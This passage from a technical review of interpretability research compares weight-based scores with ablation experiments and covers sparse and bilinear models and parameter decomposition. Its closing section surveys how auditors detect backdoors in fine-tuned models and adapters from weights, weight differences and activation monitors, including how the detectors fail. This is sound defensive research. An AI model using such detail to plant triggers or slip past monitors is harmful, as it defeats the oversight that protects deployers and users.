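| Induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% |
| Previous-token head | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| Other community heads | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% |
| Previous-token head and the 24 others | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% |

The 72.9 per cent is the best evidence for the map, because the group contains none of the five induction heads, which would be expected to make any group do well. Ablating heads separately can miss much of their combined effect. The previous-token head accounts for 1.9 per cent when Wang ablates it alone, and the other 24 heads account for 13.5 per cent as a group, but all 25 together account for 72.9 per cent. The 24 heads alone would not have stood out, since one of their five random comparison sets lost 36.1 per cent.

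The same procedure gave large losses in five other models, but the comparisons are weaker in most of them. Wang used two controls. One matches the number of heads in each layer, and the other matches only the total number and excludes community heads.

| Model | Community heads | Gain lost | Control matched by layer | Control matched by size only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
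| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 25 of 144 | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

(The layer-matched figure for GPT-2 small differs from the 1.9 per cent above because Wang drew new random sets.)

In Pythia-2.8B, the community contains more than half of the heads in 17 layers. Those layers don't have enough other heads for a separate control of the same size, so Wang filled the gap with heads from the community. These are 222 of the control's 443 heads, so its 90.5 per cent result is hard to interpret. The other control lost only 2.9 per cent, but its heads come from different layers, so the location of the heads may explain some of the difference.

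GPT-2 large is a weaker test because its community contains a quarter of all the heads, and removing that many at random also does considerable damage. Ablating the community increased the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats. It also removed more than 100 per cent of the gain, because the second block became harder to predict than the first. In GPT-Neo, even random sets destroyed most of the copying, and Wang treats that model as a caveat rather than evidence. The clearest support therefore comes from GPT-2 small and medium.

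In GPT-2 medium, ablating the five main induction heads removed only 4.7 per cent of the gain, while ablating the rest of the community removed 75.4 per cent. A researcher who looked only at those five heads would have missed most of the components that can sustain copying. But Wang used the weights only to group the heads, chose this community because it contained heads with a known function, and didn't ablate the other communities.

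### From heads to neurons and directions

Wang also ranked neurons by the strength of their connections to the five induction heads and ablated those at the top.

| Neurons ablated in GPT-2 small | Gain lost | Median loss for matched random sets |
|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Top 300 | 3.4% | 0.1% |
| Top 1,000 | 19.5% | 0.1% |

The top 1,000 neurons, 2.7 per cent of the model's total, clearly include neurons that matter for copying, but intervening on even the 100 with the strongest connections had almost no effect. In Pythia-160m, intervening on the top 1,000 removed 37.1 per cent of the gain, compared with 5.1 per cent for random sets. It also raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.42 nats, so part of the effect may be general damage.

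In another experiment, Wang pooled the weights of all the heads with the embedding and unembedding matrices to find the ten residual stream directions they use most. Of these, he selected the two with the most information about position relative to tokens. Deleting these two at every layer removed 82 to 96 per cent of the gain in six models, while deleting two random directions removed at most 3 per cent.

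Choosing directions by strength alone worked much less well. In Pythia-160m, deleting the two strongest directions removed 46 per cent of the gain, compared with 95.8 per cent for the two chosen by position. The choice by position didn't rely on weights alone, because Pythia has no separate position matrix and Wang had to estimate one from activations.

The deletions also raised the loss on ordinary text, by 9.7 nats in Pythia-2.8B and by 1.3 to 3.4 nats in the GPT-2 models. A model that guessed evenly among 50,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8 nats, so the edited Pythia model can hardly have predicted text at all.

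### Ablation as a dose

The ablations so far either leave a component alone or replace its activation with a single value. Ahmad and colleagues varied the size of the change, which let them measure a coupling as a slope and compare it with the weights.

Four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters classified statements as true or false. Each true statement was paired with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, called the core in the paper, accounted for more than half of the model's preference for the right verdict.

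Suppose a core neuron has activation a on a statement and a′ on its partner. Let m be the midpoint of the two and let Δ = a′ − a. Setting the neuron to any value v then corresponds to a dose

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ.

At λ = 1 the neuron keeps its original activation, and at λ = −1 it takes its activation from the paired statement. At λ = 0 its activation is halfway between the two, so it no longer distinguishes the true statement from the false one.

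Any ablation of the core corresponds to a point on this axis, but the same ablation can give a different dose for each pair. The table shows two invented pairs and assumes the neuron averages 3.2 over the dataset.

| Activation on the statement | Activation on its partner | Dose from zero ablation | Dose from mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | −1.5 | 0.1 |
| 3.2 | 2.8 | −15 | 1 |

Mean ablation removes nearly all of the signal from the first pair and none from the second. Zero ablation pushes both pairs past a full swap, and the second goes far past it. Averaging over the pairs would mix very different interventions.

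### Measuring a coupling

At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later component contributed to the verdict. They replaced its activation with the value it takes on the partner statement, where they had moved the core by the same amount in the opposite direction. The component's contribution E is the resulting drop in the margin between the right and wrong answers. Between λ = −1 and λ = 1, it was close to a straight line:

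E = own + γλ.

"Own" is what the component contributes when the core carries no information about the verdict, and γ is the strength of the component's coupling to the core. The component passes on the core's signal if γ is positive and works against the core if γ is negative. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with negative γ a counterweight.

For example, let own be 1 and γ be −1. The component contributes 0 in the intact model, 1 at the midpoint and 2 after a full swap. Its response to the core is the same throughout, but ablating it in the intact model would have no effect, and it would seem to switch on when the core fails. Their argument that self-repair only releases an existing opposing influence is based on this constant response.

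They tested 81 later components, which were single neurons, output channels of attention heads or singular directions. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of them, of which 52 were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses with a median error of 9 per cent of each component's range. Beyond a full swap, the response levelled off, so the law doesn't cover cases like the zero ablations in the table.

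### Predicting the coupling from weights

To see whether weights predict γ, Ahmad and colleagues measured how well the core's write vector lines up with what each later component reads. They standardised the result against 2,000 random readers in the same layer. Across the 81 components, this alignment had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the size of γ. Within single models, the correlation ranged from 0.55 to 0.82.

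This is good evidence that weights contain information about causal influence in models of a practical size. However, the alignment has no sign, so it can't distinguish a component that supports the core from one that opposes it. It also covers only the direct path through values, which leaves out routes through other components and any change in where heads attend.

The alignment also predicted the size of a component's contribution in the intact model about as well as it predicted γ, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.86 within the four models. By the law, that contribution equals own + γ, so the two quantities overlap. The weights may therefore partly indicate which components matter for the verdict in general, rather than which ones respond to the core. Estimating γ without data from the intact model left its correlation with the alignment at 0.43 to 0.83, but this doesn't settle the question.

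The choice of components probably helped too. Ahmad and colleagues selected them because their write vectors raise or lower words connected with truth or falsehood. A coupling measured at the output depends on both the link from the core to the component and the link from the component to the verdict. The selection made the second link likely to exist, so the alignment was only needed to rank components by the first. The alignment might do worse among components chosen at random.

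### Output norm and the importance of single heads

A much cruder score, the norm of a head's output matrix, did poorly in *Borrowed Geometry* (Bektursun, 2026). Bektursun took one layer from Google's language model Gemma 4 31B, froze its weights, and trained small input and output modules around it so that it could control a simulated robot arm that moves cubes.

The agent succeeded in 63.3 per cent of 30 test episodes. Bektursun then set each of the layer's 32 heads to zero in turn, which lowered success by 25.9 percentage points on average. Removing head 28, which the study had singled out because it attends to matching words in English text, caused the fourth-largest drop, 53.3 points.

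Bektursun tried to predict the drops from four properties: the norm of the head's output matrix, the size of its activations, how much they varied, and how strongly it attended to matching words. Only the norm comes from weights alone. Together, the four properties explained 15 per cent of the variation in the drops across heads (R² = 0.15). With 32 heads, four random predictors would be expected to reach about 0.13, so this is almost no evidence that the properties predict the drops.

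Comparing head 28 with similar heads weakly suggests that output norm explains most of what made it unusual, although the regression over all 32 heads found no significant effect of norm. Head 28's drop was 2.8 times the average for the three heads closest to it in activation size, but only 1.2 times the average for the three closest in output norm. The second average is weak evidence because it covers only three heads with widely different effects. Two of them lowered success by 56.7 and 60 points, so the third lowered it by only about 20.

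Measurement noise doesn't fully explain the poor prediction. With 30 episodes, the success rate for each ablated head has a standard error of up to about 9 points, but the drops in success rate had a standard deviation of 20.4 points, so most of the variation between heads was probably real. However, the sweep covers only one trained agent, and results differed between agents. In this agent, removing head 28 did 3.2 times as much damage as removing a chosen comparison head, but the average across five agents was 1.82 times.

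### What predicts agreement

The studies use different models and outcomes, so their results don't give a direct ranking of the scores. But the cases where weight scores agreed well with interventions have several things in common.

Weights work best when the measured effect is close to the connection being scored. Knittel and Pfister measured the target's own pre-activation, where virtual weights are exact if normalisation is held fixed. Ahmad and colleagues measured the verdict, which comes several nonlinear steps later, and weights gave a useful ranking but not the coupling itself. In the robot experiment, the output norm measured only how strongly a head can write, not which later components would read the result or whether the task needed it.

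Weights are also better for ranking connections by strength than for predicting the direction of their effects, partly because many of the scores discard signs. Even a signed virtual weight can mislead, because a gate can reverse its effect and the next component may write something that works against the correct answer. The position channel in layer 8 had opposite effects on the correct answer depending on the order of the names, so no single sign could have described it.

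Ablating groups of components gives more reliable results than ablating single components. A weight score can identify several redundant components, and ablating only one of them may have little effect. This could explain why the previous-token head seemed unimportant when ablated alone, despite its strong connections to every induction head. But ablating a larger group is more likely to damage the model in general, so the test needs a control group of the same size, from the same layers if possible.

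Adding activity to the score helps when sources differ widely in how active they are, but it makes the score depend on a dataset. In the one-layer study of interference weights, a score that included activations separated helpful connections from harmful ones more consistently than weight magnitude did. Knittel and Pfister's results suggest that the benefit varies between models, since the weights were nearly sufficient in three of their five.

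Most of these tests are better at detecting false alarms than missed connections. Merullo and colleagues removed the top-scoring channels, Wang ablated strongly linked groups, and *Circuit Insights* checked tokens with unusually large weights. If a component with weak connections had a large effect through a gate or an attention pattern, these tests would usually have missed it. Knittel and Pfister did remove weakly scored inputs throughout the network, and found that removing the lowest quarter had little effect on perplexity. But perplexity is an average over ordinary text, so it could hide a large effect on a rare behaviour.

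## Models and decompositions built to make weights readable

Researchers can also make weights more informative by changing the model or by dividing its parameters differently. Some remove the activation function from the MLP layers. Others train models in which most weights or most attention links are zero. A third group leaves the model unchanged and splits its weight matrices into simpler parts.

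### Bilinear layers

A bilinear layer is a gated MLP layer without an activation function on the gate, so each neuron's activation is simply the product of its two readings. Let neuron a have read vectors w_a and v_a, and let u_a be the dot product of its write vector with an output direction of interest. The layer's output along that direction is

Σ u_a (w_a · x)(v_a · x) = xᵀQx, where Q = Σ u_a w_a v_aᵀ.

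Q has one entry for each pair of stream coordinates. Its entries for the pairs (i, j) and (j, i) both multiply x_i x_j, so replacing each with their average makes Q symmetric without changing the output. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors e_i with real eigenvalues λ_i, which gives

xᵀQx = Σ λ_i (e_i · x)².

Each term depends on only one direction of the input, and the formula is exact. Suppose a neuron reads the first coordinate with one vector and the second with the other. Its activation is

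x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)².

If one coordinate is 1 and the other is 0, the two terms cancel. If both are 1, the first term is 1 and the second is 0. The eigenvectors therefore show that the neuron detects the two inputs together. The rescaling described earlier leaves Q the same, so it doesn't affect the eigenvectors.

Pearce and colleagues tested this on small networks that classify handwritten digits. For each digit, only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues were far from zero, and the leading eigenvectors resembled pen strokes. Keeping a handful of eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01 per cent. The leading eigenvectors of separately trained networks had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9.

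Without running the network, they also used the eigenvectors to design patterns that make it mistake an image for a chosen digit. Adding these patterns to images reduced accuracy much more than adding the same patterns with their pixels shuffled. In a network that had overfitted, patterns confined to the image's edge also worked. Those pixels are blank in more than 99 per cent of images, so ordinary test images would rarely trigger this flaw, which was found from the weights.

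Pearce and colleagues trained a six-layer bilinear transformer on simple children's stories. One learned output feature is active on negations such as "not" and promotes words such as "good". Q shows that the feature needs a negation and a negative sentiment together, as in the x₁x₂ example. Two eigenvectors, with eigenvalues of 0.62 and −0.66, predicted its activation with a correlation of 0.76 on inputs where it was active. The researchers say they cherry-picked this case, but in three models with up to 335 million parameters, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 for most features, again counting only inputs where the feature was active.

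These output features came from sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary of features from a model's activations, so the language results don't rest on weights alone. The dictionary also affects how simple the weights look. When Pearce and colleagues trained an autoencoder 16 times as long, the average correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.59, although the autoencoder's reconstruction error barely changed.

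Removing the activation function raises the loss only slightly. A small bilinear model had a loss of 1.337, compared with 1.321 for a SwiGLU model trained for the same number of passes through the data and 1.336 for one trained for the same amount of time. Pearce and colleagues also converted TinyLlama-1.1B, an existing SwiGLU model, by gradually making its gate function linear during 400 million tokens of further training. Its final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained on the same tokens with the gate unchanged.

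The eigenvectors describe only one layer at a time. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), an earlier paper on the method, notes that the number of first-layer eigenvectors grows exponentially with the number of layers an output is traced back through. With a stream of width 512, there would be about 262,000 for two layers and 18 quadrillion for six. Normalisation also remains a complication because it divides both readings by the scale S, and therefore the layer's output by S², which varies with the input.

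Softmax attention is a larger obstacle. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) replaces the softmax pattern with the product of two linear attention patterns. Each pattern multiplies a query by a key, so their product has degree 4 in the input, and multiplying by the values makes the block a polynomial of degree 5. The paper states that such transformers perform comparably to standard ones on language tasks. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) describes TensorLens, which writes an ordinary transformer as a single large operator. But that operator differs for every input, so computing it requires running the model.

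Even in a fully polynomial model, an eigenvector with a large eigenvalue contributes nothing if the stream never has a component along it.

### Training with few nonzero weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A zero weight removes a direct connection for every input, so there are far fewer connections to examine.

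To find circuits, the researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two possible next tokens. For each task, they trained a mask that keeps or deletes individual neurons, attention channels, and reads from and writes to single residual stream coordinates. They set each deleted part to its average activation, and trained the mask for both task accuracy and a small circuit. Circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss.

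One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early neuron detects opening quotes of either kind, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the quote and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. These two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them.

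Gao and colleagues used another circuit to predict a mistake. To decide whether a list is nested, the model averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens, so a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model did make this error, and so did dense models of similar ability. But the six channels in this circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues think the circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task.

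Single weights are easier to explain in weight-sparse transformers than in dense ones. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* uses a language model to write a short account of when a given weight matters, then checks the account on new text. The accounts held up for 17 to 35 per cent of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 5 to 9 per cent in two dense ones.

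Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to produce interpretable frontier models. They also trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one, with maps that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quote and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other quotation mark. A similar experiment on a second task had a weaker effect.

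### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of three tasks, but only some did on the third. Drori also found several signs that the circuits didn't reflect how the full models worked.

One test used a nonsense task in which the pruned model had to continue a sentence with "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95 per cent accuracy, while the real task of choosing "she" or "he" needed about 10 nodes. The pruning method can evidently assemble a behaviour from parts that the full model never uses together in that way.

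Some components also have different roles in the full and pruned models. One head attends strongly to the name in the full model but equally to every token in the pruned one. The pruned model still works because it keeps only value channels that are nearly inactive except on names. In another circuit, a node that identifies questions in the pruned model doesn't do so in the full one.

Some circuits failed on new inputs that the full model handled well. In sentences such as "when Mia was at the store, Leo urged", the next word should be a pronoun that matches the gender of the first person named. Drori pruned one model 100 times using only sentences with one male and one female name. On such sentences, a circuit can also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. Of the 77 runs that reached the target loss, many produced circuits that gave the correct pronoun almost no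 probability when both names had the same gender. The full model got 81 per cent of those sentences right, so it can't have been relying on this shortcut.

Normalisation helps small circuits look sufficient. Suppose ten nodes each write 1 towards the correct answer in a stream of length 50, giving a signal of 0.2 after normalisation. If pruning leaves two of those nodes in a stream of length 10, the normalised signal is still 0.2. When Drori fixed the normalisation scales at their original values, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. Fixing the scales made circuits generalise better in a larger model but worse in a smaller one.

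Drori blames the pruning method and says the results are not evidence against sparse training. The results also don't directly test Gao and colleagues' circuits, because Drori replaced deleted activations with zero instead of the average. Drori suspects that averages would have given more faithful circuits. Gao and colleagues showed that deleting their circuits from the full model severely harms performance. This shows that the parts are necessary, but not that each part does the same job in the full model as in the circuit. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't meet the stricter standard of still working when the deleted parts take random values from other inputs.

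### Sparse attention after training

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of attention links in an already trained model. For every pair of token positions, a head opens a link with a probability that depends on how well the query and key match, and nothing passes through a closed link. Training minimises the expected number of open links while keeping the loss below a set limit.

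When Draye and colleagues retrained the models, they let GPT-2's loss rise only from 3.48 to 3.50, and OLMo-7B's from 2.25 to 2.29. The retrained models used 0.22 and 0.44 per cent of their possible attention links, respectively. The researchers then ranked components by activation patching and counted how many it took to account for 90 per cent of the preference for the correct answer. The retrained models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads than the originals, and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention links. For copying a sequence of letters, the number of heads needed in GPT-2 fell from 61 to 9.

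The attention pattern becomes sparse here, but the weight matrices remain dense, and one still has to run the model to see which attention links are active on a given input. The smaller circuits describe the retrained model, and the original may have solved the same task differently. Draye and colleagues tried replacing deleted activations with zero and with the average, and reported whichever gave the smaller circuit for each model. Drori's results are a reason to be cautious about that choice.

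### Splitting the parameters of an ordinary model

Parameter decomposition keeps the original model and writes its weights as a sum of components, only a few of which should matter on any one input. Turner and colleagues thought a better set of components would simplify their one-layer model, and parameter decomposition is one way to look for such a set.

Attribution-based parameter decomposition, the earliest version, uses gradients to estimate which components matter on each input, so it can make the same errors as attribution patching. Each component is also as large as the whole model, so the method takes a lot of memory and compute. Stochastic parameter decomposition splits each weight matrix into much smaller subcomponents, each with one read vector and one write vector, and replaces the gradient estimates with random ablations.

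Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the stochastic method at Goodfire, an interpretability company. Their training procedure repeats three steps:

1. Run the model on text and feed its activations to a second network, which gives each subcomponent an importance between 0 and 1 at each token position.
2. Multiply each subcomponent by a number between its importance and 1, and add the results to make new weight matrices. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays intact, while one with an importance of 0 can shrink by any amount.
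3. Run the model with the new matrices, and adjust the subcomponents and the second network to keep the output close to the original while making the importances as small as possible.

The stochastic method draws the multipliers at random. Braun and colleagues also search for the multipliers that do the most damage, a method they call adversarial ablation.

These methods therefore depend on text data as well as the weights. They divide the weights into parts, but they learn where to divide them, and which parts matter, by running and ablating the model on a particular body of text, so different text could lead to a different division.

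### Ablations that the real weights allow

The subcomponents and a small remainder add up to the model's actual weights, so removing a subcomponent is an edit that someone could make to the real model. Many other decompositions, including transcoders, lack this property.

For example, suppose three features point in evenly spaced directions a, b and c in a two-dimensional stream, and a layer doubles its input. A transcoder could give each feature its own unit, which would let a researcher switch off only the unit for a. No edit to the layer's weights could have that effect, because the three directions add up to zero. Since a = −(b + c), any matrix that doubles b and c must also double a. The transcoder therefore describes three separable mechanisms, although the layer has only one. The Transformer Circuits Thread, an online journal from Anthropic, gives toy examples in which transcoders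 reproduce a model's output by a different computation.

An explanation can match real edits and still hide parts that cancel. Suppose subcomponent A adds 5 to a logit and subcomponent B subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both might seem irrelevant, but removing only one shifts the logit by 5. Braun and colleagues call a decomposition mechanistically faithful only if ablating any combination of the parts labelled unimportant preserves the output. This rule also excludes a decomposition that stores the answer to each input in a separate component, because those components would interfere with one another when left on.

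The approach assumes that a network's mechanisms add up to its weights. This holds in some toy models but is an open question for language models, where many mechanisms may share the same neurons.

### Results on a small language model

Braun and colleagues decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. Of 38,912 available subcomponents, the method used about 10,000, and an average of 205 mattered at each token position. Giving the method more subcomponents didn't increase the number it used, whereas transcoders tend to split their features further as they grow.

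The decomposition loses some of the model's ability. The original model's loss was 2.71. With only the important subcomponents, the loss was between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off. The original model had reached that level after about a tenth of its training. The decomposition also failed under strong adversarial ablation. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging combinations of ablations, and 40.2 after 320 steps. Some of this failure may be unavoidable, because a strong enough search can exploit otherwise harmless interference. Braun and colleagues don't know how much robustness to require.

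An example shows why the type of ablation matters. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Braun and colleagues searched twice for the subcomponents behind this prediction, once with adversarial ablations and once without. The table shows the probability of "her" under three treatments of the remaining subcomponents.

| Search method | Subcomponents kept | Others removed | Others randomly reduced | Others adversarially reduced |
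|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without adversarial ablation | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | Below 0.0005 |
| With adversarial ablation | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents have a simple interpretation. One path carries the femaleness of "princess" forward, and another uses "lost" to predict a pronoun. The six subcomponents even outperform the full model, much as Drori's circuits could do tasks that the full model didn't, but they leave out the parts that suppress competing predictions. The larger set is more robust but still incomplete, and Braun and colleagues don't try to explain all 150.

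Braun and colleagues also used the method to compare weights directly with interventions inside attention. They scored pairs of query and key subcomponents by how strongly their vectors interact at each distance between tokens, computing the scores from weights and using activations only to set the sign. In layer 1, the query and key subcomponents with the largest norms interacted most strongly at short distances in several heads. Ablating that query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while ablating the others they tested in that layer did not. Here a large weight did indicate a large effect. Scoring one head at a time would have missed that the mechanism spanned several heads.

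Another query subcomponent in the same layer is strongly active on most forms of "to be" and similar verbs, but ablating it makes no difference on many of them. It usually matters only when a word such as "it" or "there" came earlier, because otherwise the query has no matching key.

Braun and colleagues also edited the model by hand. To turn emoticons into surprised faces, they took a subcomponent that is active on the first character of emoticons and replaced its write vector with one that promotes the letter "o". The edit worked, but it had more side effects than a conventional small update trained on 947 examples. They had picked this task because it seemed to involve few subcomponents.

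## What an audit can conclude from parameters alone

Most models that someone might audit are ordinary dense networks, which were not trained to have readable weights. An auditor may still prefer to start by examining the parameters without running the model.

One reason to audit a model's parameters is to cover inputs that nobody thought to test. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) considers a company that pays a contractor to fine-tune a model, or train an existing model further for a particular purpose. The result may contain a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input includes a secret trigger. A tester who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to type it, but the weights are the same whether or not the trigger is in the input.

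Another reason to audit parameters alone is to avoid running an untrusted model. Public repositories such as Hugging Face hold thousands of adapters, small files of added matrices that modify a base model. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* that a repository may need to screen these files before letting anyone run them. A company that receives regular updates may also want to know what changed between two versions. Sometimes the auditor has little besides the file, since developers often release a model's weights but not its training data, as Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) note in *Watch the Weights*.

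### Which claims need which evidence

| Audit claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| This file contains the model that the evaluators tested | A comparison of the two files |
| The update changed only the attention matrices | The difference between the two sets of weights |
| The model has 18 layers and gated neurons | The parameters and the code that runs them |
| Component A has no path to component B | The parameters and the code, with every route checked |
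| These 100 components deserve a closer look | A weight score |
| This component affects the model's answers about loans | An intervention on stated inputs |
| This component makes refusals more likely | An intervention on stated inputs |
| The model has no hidden behaviour | More than weight reading and testing can provide |

An auditor can settle the first four claims from the parameters, within limits. Two files with identical parameters compute the same function if the same code runs them. Files with different parameters can also compute the same function, because rescaling can change the weights without changing the function. Matching parameters don't prove that the developer's online service runs the file the auditor received.

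Subtracting an old weight matrix from a new one gives the change ΔW. For the same input vector a, the matrix's output changes by exactly ΔW · a, whose length is at most the largest singular value of ΔW times the length of a. If these are 0.01 and 10, the output moves by at most 0.1. This limit applies only to that matrix's output, and a gate or an attention head later in the network could turn a shift of 0.1 into a much larger one.

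To show that one component can't affect another, an auditor has to rule out every route between them, and a virtual weight of zero rules out only the direct one. For example, a neuron in the last MLP layer can't affect any attention head during a single forward pass, because no head comes after it. But when the model generates text, that neuron may affect which token comes next, and every head can read that token on the next pass.

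### Three findings that weights can't support

Suppose an auditor reads the weights of a model that a bank uses to answer customers, and writes down three findings.

An audit of parameters alone cannot conclude that a feature drives the model's offers to move money just because it has the largest virtual weight to the token "transfer". Suppose the weight is 6, so the feature multiplies the token's odds by about 400, but the feature is active only in Polish text, where "transfer" would otherwise have a probability of one in a billion. The feature raises this to about one in 2.5 million, and the model still almost never writes the word.

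A small weight change can also have a large effect, so the auditor can't conclude that an update is harmless because it raised the weight from an account-number feature to one neuron's gate by only 0.02. If the feature's activation is 100, the gate reading rises by 2, which is enough to open a ReLU gate by taking its reading from −1 to 1. If the neuron's other reading is 50, its activation then rises from 0 to 50.

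The third finding is that a gated neuron makes the model more cautious, because its write vector points in a direction that promotes refusals. On the bank's inputs, however, the gate factor is 2 and the other reading is −3, so the activation is −6 and the neuron subtracts that direction from the stream.

Signs can also be ambiguous when an auditor compares two versions of a model. A singular value decomposition of ΔW remains valid if both the input and output directions of a channel are reversed. Bulut notes that when a token aligns strongly with an output direction, its treatment has changed, but it may have become either more or less likely.

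### Monitoring directions taken from a weight difference

Zhong and Raghunathan use ΔW to choose which activation directions to monitor while the model runs. For each of the two matrices per layer that write to the residual stream, they keep the 20 output directions of ΔW with the largest singular values. They run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations and record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between its activations and each direction. If the similarity at any token of a new input falls outside a direction's range, the method flags the input and widens that range.

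They also derive a limit on false alarms. If n ordinary inputs arrive in random order, the last one has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so lowering this limit to 1 per cent would take 256,000 ordinary inputs. The true rate can be much lower, because one unusual input may set several records at once.

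Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of training method and trigger, using models that comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present. In eight combinations, the detection method flagged 93 to 100 per cent of completions with the trigger. In the ninth it flagged 67 per cent, probably because the trigger words were common in the ordinary conversations. It did much better when the test was repeated with different words. False alarms never exceeded 0.7 per cent. For three models trained to forget a topic, the method flagged between 36 and 95 per cent of completions about that topic.

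Access to the base model matters too. With directions taken from the fine-tuned weights instead of from ΔW, their difference from the base weights, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others.

Another, open-ended audit involved running three public models on a million conversations and reading the conversations with the most extreme similarities. In Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 directions were related to emoji, compared with one or two in the OLMo and Llama models. On 50 new prompts that suited emoji, Qwen used them in 50 per cent of its answers, OLMo in 26 per cent and Llama in 6 per cent. But this kind of audit can only find behaviour that occurs in the conversations, so it would miss a backdoor unless one of them contained its trigger.

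### Looking for a backdoor without running the model

Bulut tested whether a weight difference alone is enough to audit an update. The models were versions of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google language model, fine-tuned to write code for web requests. In the backdoored versions, a trigger phrase made the generated code contact an address ending in "invalid" instead of "test". A script condensed each weight difference into a one-page summary. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, read the summary and a description of the update's intended changes, then judged whether the update did anything else relevant to security.

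The most informative part of the page covers the last MLP layer. For each of 115 tokens that occur in typical answers, the script feeds the token's embedding through the old and new versions of that layer, multiplies the difference between the outputs by the unembedding, and lists the five tokens with the largest increases. On the page for one backdoored model, "invalid" was at the top of the row for "test". The script passes no text through the model, but it does evaluate one layer, including its nonlinearity, on artificial inputs. An auditor can learn from the page what a backdoor does, but not what triggers it.

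For comparison, Bulut gave the same reader a page based on twelve runs, in which the base model and the updated model each processed six ordinary tasks with their correct answers. The page listed tokens that the update had made at least twice as likely. None of the tasks contained the trigger.

| Updates | Flagged from the weights | Flagged from the twelve runs |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, all layers trained | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
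| Clean, all layers trained | 7 of 320 | 1 of 160 |
| Backdoored adapters | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean adapters | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

The first row's difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07), but the difference for backdoored adapters is far too large to be chance. These adapters changed only attention matrices, so the part of the page about the last MLP layer was empty. The runs worked without the trigger because the backdoor had leaked into ordinary behaviour. Even on normal tasks, the update made "invalid" more likely where an address should end in "test". A backdoor that leaked less would be harder to find this way.

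In the small model, the size of a change was a poor guide to whether an update was backdoored. On the example page, the boost to "invalid" was 9.9 standard deviations above its average in clean updates, but the most unusual boost in a clean update was anywhere from 5.8 to 14.2 standard deviations above average. A rule that looked only at the largest boost caught none of the 47 backdoored updates. In a trial with a 1-billion-parameter model, a version of the same rule was right in all 81 reviews. An auditor who had tested the rule on only one of these models would have been badly wrong about the other.

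To check what the reader relied on, Bulut deleted the rows that revealed the redirect, and the number of flagged updates fell from 41 to zero. Deleting the same number of other rows left it at 41. The page was much less useful for some other kinds of backdoor. The reader flagged 14 of 16 updates that redirected requests to a different new ending, 6 of 15 that added an extra request, and none of 12 that changed a single character of the address. A simple script that looked for new words in addresses caught 40 of the 47 original backdoors, but with 26 false alarms instead of 7.

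### Detectors that learn from labelled examples

Other detectors don't try to work out what an update does. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues take the changes to the query, key, value and output matrices of a single layer and compute five statistics for each:

- the norm
- the largest singular value
- the largest singular value's share of the total
- the entropy of the singular values, which is low when a few of them dominate
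- the kurtosis, which is high when a few entries are extreme

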